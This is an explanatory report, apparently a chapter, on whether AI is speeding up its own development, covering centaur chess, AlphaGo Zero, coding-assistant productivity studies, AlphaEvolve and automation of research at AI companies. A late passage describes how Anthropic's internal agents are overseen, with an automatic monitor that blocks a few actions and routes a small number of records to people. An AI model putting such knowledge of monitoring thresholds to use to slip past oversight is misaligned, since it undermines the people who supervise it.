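The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from them with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with Stockfish's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Average error is probably the fairer measure, since a team that compares several engines may agree with another engine more often without playing any better.

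The most useful figures come from 2014, when 30 entrants in a long online tournament could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds the centaurs led the engines by 53.5 points to 42.5:

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
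| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs had White more often, which helped them because White moves first. With the colours evened out, they would have scored about 54 per cent. Two equal sides would produce a gap that large by luck about one time in eight, so the lead is weak evidence that people still helped. One privately owned engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. People still won the tournament. The final table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Anson Williams and his helpers first, with 20.5 points out of 29.

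By then the people seldom out-thought the engines. According to Nickel, their work included managing the clock, choosing openings, comparing programs, and picking between moves that an engine rated equal. They also lost time and made mistakes. In one game Erdogan Günes trusted his engines when they rated a position level, and he exchanged pieces into a drawn ending when a queen check would have won. On an ordinary machine Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the check, and another leading engine took 80 minutes to begin to favour it. His opponent saw the danger at once because he was running a third engine that was already analysing the check.

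Three years later the advantage had almost disappeared. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of a 2017 tournament, one entrant noted that centaurs had taken the first two places but called their lead over the best engines negligible. The entrant wrote that playing as a centaur had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Another entrant, Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a large collection of computer-analysed openings, had found hardly any difficult position in about a year and a half that more calculation could not solve. He thought most wins now came from errors in prepared openings or from weak opponents. These are players' opinions, and accidents also affected freestyle results. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, a participant's review of one event, points out that missed games and blunders changed the final standings.

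People seem to have remained useful for a few years longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes winning a 2017 game with a bishop move he had prepared in advance. The move appears to lose a piece, and earlier players and engines had overlooked it. But he won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He says strong events now regularly end without a single win, and a player commenting on *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* recalled one with 54 draws and one decisive game.

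Edwards blames engines that judge positions with neural networks. In one game of the final, he was carrying out a plan too long for the engines of the time to detect. But it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess, so his opponent escaped defeat.

The draws do not prove that people add nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two very strong sides will draw whether or not one has a little extra help. The correspondence championship also has no entries from engines running for days by themselves, so there is nothing to compare the human players with. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) declared that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams, but it relied on the victory of DeepMind's AlphaZero over another program, and AlphaZero had not played a centaur. The tournament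 evidence better fits a gradual decline, from a clear human contribution in 2005 to a small and uncertain one in 2014 and very little by 2017.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero's method came from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had begun by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero had only the rules, and it started by playing at random. Its loop worked like this:

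1. The program plays against itself. For each position a neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search tries out continuations, mostly those the network favours, and uses the network to judge where they lead. It does this 1,600 times per move, and the moves it tries most often are usually better than the network's first choice.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
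4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
5. If the new network wins at least 55 per cent of 400 games against the old one, it takes over. With better first guesses, the next search wastes less effort and finds still better moves.

Suppose the network gives an obvious capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet defensive move 5 per cent. The search finds that the capture loses a whole group of stones five moves later, so it uses most of its 1,600 attempts on the quiet move. After training on many such positions, the network will suggest the quiet move immediately, and the next search can start from there and look for something better.

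AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to none at the end of the three days. Training produced a new candidate network about every six minutes, whereas a new generation of chips takes years.

The team then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, a later version that had won 60 straight online games against professionals, by 89 games to 11. But progress had slowed sharply. The figures below combine the ratings in the *Nature* paper with the dates that DeepMind gave for when the program passed each earlier version:

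| Days of training | Rating at the end | Points gained per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | above 3,739 (AlphaGo Lee) | over 1,200 |
| 3–21 | about 4,858 (AlphaGo Master) | at most 62 |
| 21–40 | 5,185 | 17 |

On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a steady gain in points would mean odds that grow exponentially. If the level is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, its growth rate fell from as much as 43 per cent a day in the second period to about 10 per cent a day in the third. The loop strength was therefore below one, even though there were no people in the loop to slow it down. Another measure of skill might give a different figure, and perfect play sets a limit in Go, however distant. Even so, this result is a reason not to assume that a loop will run away as soon as people leave it.

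Two features of Go made it easy for a program to improve itself. The rules are exact, so the program could simulate any game without waiting for anything to happen in the world. It could also score games automatically and with certainty, so a network got no credit for play that only looked good. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

Only better play fed back into AlphaGo Zero's training loop. The network took in a board and put out moves and a forecast, and it could not propose a different training method. People had designed the network, the search and the learning rule, which stayed the same from the first day of training to the fortieth. People also supplied the chips and decided to make the network deeper. AlphaGo Zero improved repeatedly, unlike the compiler that improves itself only once, because each stronger network produced new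 games to learn from. But becoming superhuman at Go made it no better at designing Go programs.

### Teams outside chess

Chess might be a special case, so it helps to look at other kinds of work. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever partner was better alone.

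People working with AI usually did better than either alone when the people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, went better than tasks that involved choosing between options, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons. Most of the systems came before today's language models, so the averages are a poor guide to current teams.

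*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes a simulation with chess programs that suggests why a stronger partner is hard to help. One program imitated a good amateur, and the other, Leela, had learned by playing against itself. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. When the partners were of similar strength, the better one scored 40 per cent alone against a standard opponent. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored 50 per cent at best. With a manager that had learned only from positions and results, and could not see the suggested moves, the team scored 54 per cent. With an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, it scored 80 per cent.

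Shoresh and Loewenstein then gave the amateur stronger and stronger versions of Leela as a partner. The benefit of teamwork shrank, and at the two largest gaps in strength neither ordinary manager gained anything. The oracle still gained, so the amateur was sometimes right when Leela was wrong, but the ordinary managers could not identify those cases. No real team could use the oracle, and the amateur, which stood in for a human, was a program that never looked ahead. But because its skill stayed fixed while Leela got stronger, it is a fair model of a person whose tools improve every year.

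*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies how an AI should use a limited number of interventions in a person's chess game. In a preliminary analysis, interventions for weaker players came disproportionately when the opponent's king was exposed, but those for stronger players did not. An AI helper therefore has to take into account the player's strength as well as the position.

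*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against treating augmentation as proof of synergy, which requires a team to outperform both the person and the program. It also argues that people can still contribute as machines improve by taking on different tasks. In chess, they moved from finding moves to choosing between engines. Programs may take over that task too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that chooses between engines.

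### Is research like a game?

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's estimate that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go, after which people became a liability. A reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information to all human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had done the same when chess seemed to favour partnership. His reply points out an inconsistency in Kasparov and Cowen's position but doesn't answer the objection.

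Gwern's comparison still has some merit. People have often expected to keep judgement for themselves while machines do the calculation, and in chess they kept it only for a while. The same could happen with choosing research directions. In the comparison of research decisions mentioned near the beginning, a recent model already beat the human researchers more than half the time. If machines come to make such choices better than researchers do, a researcher who overrules them will tend to make the choice worse, as a centaur player does by overruling a stronger engine.

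The comparison is limited because a chess game is one task, in which every move a person chooses replaces one the engine would have chosen, while research consists of many tasks. A person can take on the tasks the machine does badly without interfering in those it does well, and may remain necessary as long as the machine does even one task badly. That person could improve the whole process even while slowing it down. Draws also left people little to add to the result in chess, and AI research has no known equivalent.

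The greatest difference between these games and research is in how results are scored. Some research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, resemble games because a computer can check the answer in seconds. Others need long experiments whose results are open to dispute. AlphaGo Zero finished and scored about 19 games a second in its three-day run. A laboratory that needed a week-long training run to test each idea would take about 94,000 years to test as many ideas, one at a time, as AlphaGo Zero played games. It can run smaller experiments in parallel, but then a person or a program has to judge whether the results will hold at full scale.

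## AI assistants for programmers

Programming, much of which a computer can check in seconds, was one of the first kinds of work where people widely adopted AI. Because some programmers build AI, their assistants are the first step in today's self-improvement loop.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of assistant. Autocomplete, which became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the programmer's own machine, write and edit code while the programmer works alongside. Autonomous agents work on a task on their own and then submit a pull request, a set of changes that someone else normally reviews before merging it into the shared code. Autocomplete plainly augments the programmer. Autonomous agents automate the writing of code, but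 people remain part of the process as long as someone reviews the result.

### The 2025 trial

The best-known measurement, now out of date, is a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

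Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with an error range of 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which can go up without anyone getting more done. AI may write longer code for the same job, or a developer may split one change into three pull requests. METR avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before the coin toss, so only the time could vary.

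The setting was unusual, however, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned that many of these were specific to the setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21 per cent, again with a wide margin of error.

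Both figures are out of date, because today's assistants are far more capable. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how much the developers in METR's study thought AI had changed their speed and how much METR found it had.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the original developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both margins of error include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because it could no longer get a fair sample of developers or tasks.

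Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

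Selection had already affected the first trial somewhat. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Leaving out a few tasks can change the result a great deal. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine would each take two hours without AI and ten minutes less with it, and the tenth would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.5, a saving of 51 per cent. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 8 per cent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

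But the 51 per cent figure could be misleading too, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task. In that case, AI made the task worth doing, and the benefit is the value of the task rather than 18 hours of saved work.

### Speed and value

That distinction is central to a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) carried out between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave a median answer between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question.

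METR gives an example of how gains in speed and value can differ. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does the rest of the week's work at the usual speed. Doing all of it without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic can truthfully report a 3.9x speedup. But if the website hardly matters to the research, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

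Value is the better guide to whether AI is speeding up AI development, but it is harder to judge, and there are reasons to think people overestimate it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR contacted by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The true median could therefore be well below 1.4x.

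### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid the problem of people misjudging their own speed. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests but includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

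Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is an uplift of 1.46x. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other methods range from 14 to 42 per cent.

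Engineers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. As He and colleagues point out, this is consistent with the slowdown that METR found in mature projects.

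The company was close to an ideal case, with no limit on what its developers could spend on AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, as developers drew on a fast-growing outside input, the computing power behind the models.

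### From written code to released software

A pull request is still some distance from a finished product. Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain survives the rest of the journey, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the tool was in wide use. The figures below compare developers who have adopted all three generations of assistant with developers who have none:

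| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A 180 per cent increase in commits thus led to a 30 per cent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller gain by the human work that each later stage also needs. AI multiplies the code, but extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. If code and human work count equally at some stage, and the human work stays the same, this elasticity means that doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent.

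The share of code that AI writes is an equally poor guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but had increased developers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end, but increased output by a factor of perhaps one and a half. The high shares that AI companies report for their own code need the same caution.

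The 30 per cent figure is based on a count of releases and does not measure how much each one contains, so a project that put twice as many features into each release would seem to have gained nothing. Demirer and colleagues also had no data on software that companies use only internally, which includes most of the code that trains AI models. A laboratory can benefit from a better training program without releasing it. The losses in AI research could therefore be smaller than on GitHub, or they could arise at different stages.

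### Review, testing and deciding what to build

The shortage of human time is easiest to see in code review. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having people read a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that any person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

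Other studies find light review elsewhere, but they differ on whether AI is the cause. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that the share of pull requests reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones than for others. But the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor had submitted, and reviewers were writing fewer comments per line on every kind of code.

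The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code takes longer to approve. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. It suggests that developers may give some agents simpler tasks.

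If people can safely stop reviewing changes, review is only a temporary bottleneck, and the loop will speed up as they do less of it. So far, the company's developers have not had to undo a larger share of their changes. However, that measure would miss faults that take a long time to appear, or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. If such problems exist, some of the time saved now will be lost later, when engineers have to deal with them.

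Testing can delay work even if nobody reads the code. When a training run is the only way to tell whether a change works, programmers who write code faster end up with more changes waiting for the same computers.

Deciding what to build is harder to measure, but when code is easier to write, people may write more that nobody much needs. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four online stores they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not increased in any of them. A growing share attracted hardly any users. The data cannot show whether the new applications are poor or people need more time to find them. METR describes something similar among researchers, who may use AI to build an interactive display of their data that looks good but adds little to the project.

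### A higher level or faster improvement

Even an accurate figure for uplift is not a loop strength. Imagine two laboratories, each of which brings out a series of AI models, with the software behind each model twice as efficient as the last. Their staff use these models in their own research:

| Laboratory | Uplift with first model | Uplift with second model | Uplift with third model |
|---|---|---|---|
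| A | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| B | 1.1x | 1.32x | 1.58x |

Staff at A gain more from every model in the table, but their uplift never grows, so the assistants add nothing to A's loop strength. At B, each doubling of software efficiency makes the staff 20 per cent more productive, or about 0.26 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement. Suppose the rest of the loop has a strength of 0.8, as in the chip industry, and progress is proportional to the staff's productivity. A's total strength is then 0.8, so its growth rate falls despite the large uplift. B's total is 1.06, so its progress speeds up by itself for as long as the pattern lasts.

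The measurement most relevant to loop strength is therefore the increase in useful research when people move to a better model. Lines of code are the worst guide, because they mostly measure how much text the AI has written. Self-reports can cover the value of the work and can be repeated every year, but they may be wrong. A controlled trial measures a real effect on time, but only for one set of tools and tasks. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial that measured the benefit of extra capability, for instance by giving some researchers a newer model than others. Comparing existing studies is no substitute, because they measure productivity in too many different ways. In a review of the research, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five.

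Most field studies compare people who have AI with people who do not, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. The result in its title suggests that the link between better AI and more work may be weak. Demirer and colleagues, however, report larger gains with more advanced tools. Commits rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones, and the timing of these increases followed major model launches. But these are gains in coding activity, and most of them disappeared before release.

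He and colleagues could not detect the effect of three new Claude models released during their study. As a check, they tested a made-up release in August 2025 and found an apparent effect as large as for the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so any date would have seemed to mark an improvement. Part of the gain at the company probably also came from developers learning to use the tools, which would make output climb for months even if the models stayed the same. That climb can look like acceleration, but it should level off once people have learned what the tools can do.

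Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. By these figures, the multiplier grew 54 per cent in the first year and was expected to grow 25 per cent in the second. The apparent slowdown may not be real, because respondents had to recall the 2025 figure and guess the 2027 one.

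Cunningham and colleagues turn such figures into a rough test. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in METR's first trial, so research productivity would have had to increase more than ninefold between the two to meet that condition. A doubling, the top of the range in METR's survey, comes to about 4 per cent per point. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, comes to only 9 per cent.

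These percentages probably overstate the loop's strength, because they treat a gain for workers as an equal gain for research. Research also needs computers to run experiments, and making programmers faster does not add chips. However, the latest models could give a much larger gain than the average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

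## AI in the research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Unlike most programmers, some of the people who use AI assistants at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also build the next models, so part of any gain from the assistants goes into improving them. Nearly all the figures on this feedback loop come from the companies themselves.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the tool that engineers at Berkeley later used to improve a processor's memory rules. It improves a program by repeated trial:

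1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives every version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a request to Gemini, Google's language model.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code. A small, fast version of the model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
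4. Computers run each new version and score it. Cheap tests come first, so that bad versions drop out early.
5. The better versions go into the database and become starting points for later ones. The database also keeps some variety, so that the search does not get stuck on one approach.

Google used AlphaEvolve on the code that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a chip has to cut into tiles small enough for its fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing it. The new rule made the multiplication code 23 per cent faster on average, but reduced Gemini's total training time by only about 1 per cent.

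The two figures are consistent. Code that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so if this saved 1 per cent of the total time, the code must have accounted for about 5 per cent of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

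This is a complete loop, because Gemini helped speed up the training of its successors. But each saving comes only once, like the gain from a compiler that compiles itself, unless the next Gemini is also better at finding savings. The AlphaEvolve team called the gains moderate and said that one turn of the loop took months. A large training run alone can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Engineers also still chose the problem, wrote the test and decided whether to use the result.

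AlphaEvolve probably did more for the engineers than for the training run. Work on such code used to take them months, but with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments. They could spend the saved time on other parts of Gemini, though Google has not measured the effect.

### Why easily scored tasks improve first

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

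The comparison between models is impressive because they all started from the same code. But Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much waste the original code contains. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains Claude. Each new model also starts from the unimproved code, so the 52x speedup does not build on the 3x speedup.

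Small training programs can be very inefficient. In a public contest based on NanoGPT, a simple program for training a small language model, volunteers try to reach a fixed level of quality in the least time on eight Nvidia chips. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025 they cut the record from 45 minutes to under three. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can reproduce each improvement, starting from the previous record. The models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. Anthropic's figures, which come from a different exercise, suggest that newer models would do much better.

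Tasks like these improve early because a computer can score them. A model can make thousands of attempts and keep the best, as AlphaEvolve does. Developers can also train a model on how its own attempts scored, and Chan and Winter's group attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of training. Automatic scoring also makes progress on these tasks easy to report, so published results probably give too favourable a picture of AI research as a whole.

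An automatic score can even help with a fairly open problem. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves and shared their findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents had solved only part of the problem that the score was meant to represent.

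### More code from each engineer

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged for production in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experiments are included.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of output at these companies, as it is elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic likewise says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity.

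One of its examples shows why the real gain is hard to quantify. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so Claude did not save four years of work.

Anthropic has also begun to automate code review, which was slowing its engineers down. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff capacity is another bottleneck, since Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

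In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. This makes it a better question than most, because it excludes extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. The median answer was about 4x. But the answers are guesses, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate their gains.

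Even a true 4x gain in labour would not make research four times as fast. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as a benefit equal to having all the employees work five times faster. Their experiments would still take as long as before. Suppose that an idea takes two days of a researcher's work and three days of waiting for a training run. Working four times as fast would cut the total from five days to three and a half, a speedup of about 1.4 times. The researcher can work on other ideas during the wait, but those need computers too.

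### Which experiment to run next

In the comparison of research decisions mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time. Because of how Anthropic picked the decisions, this is much weaker evidence than it seems that AI has begun to overtake people at choosing what to try.

Anthropic's staff reviewed real sessions in which researchers used Claude to investigate questions such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that turned out to be a mistake. They gave each model the work up to that moment and had it propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which also had the record of how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

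The people in this comparison had therefore all made a poor choice. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If models win 64 per cent of comparisons with poor choices and 20 per cent of those with strong ones, they match people overall only if about two-thirds of all decisions are poor. Nobody has published the real proportion, but it is probably lower, because researchers who chose poorly that often would get little done.

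The rise over time is more informative. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time on the same 129 moments, so five months of development added 13 percentage points. A model that proposes good alternatives when a researcher has gone wrong could also be a useful adviser. But the researcher would have to recognise when to take the advice, which the ordinary managers in the chess simulations failed to do.

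### What "leads" means

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. By its reckoning, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The word comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is named after a catalogue of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI, a research institute, listed more than sixty tasks that AI companies carry out, from deciding what to work on to watching over a training run, and rated how far AI had automated each:

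| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
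| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Most of Anthropic's work is at level 3. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90 per cent of it is at level 3 or 4, and none of the areas the company measured has reached level 5. A person still directs even the work that Claude leads, so it only just counts as augmentation. People were still part of the loop at Anthropic in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) was still reporting the September measurement on 17 October.

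Those people cannot be watching the agents closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for another automatic check, and sent about 50 of the most serious to a person. Staff also see the results of the tasks they set, but they depend on other programs to monitor most of what happens in between.

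The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of speed. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work entirely and supervising it took no time, the staff could do everything else 1.35 times as fast. Faster work at level 3 would raise that figure, and time spent on supervision would lower it. The share can also rise without people giving up any of their old tasks. When a kind of work comes to take little effort, such as building small tools to explore data, staff will ask for more of it, and all the additional work will count as led by AI.

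The ratings also involve some guesswork. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but a difference of a few points between two readings might be.

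### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met this goal by its own measurements. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

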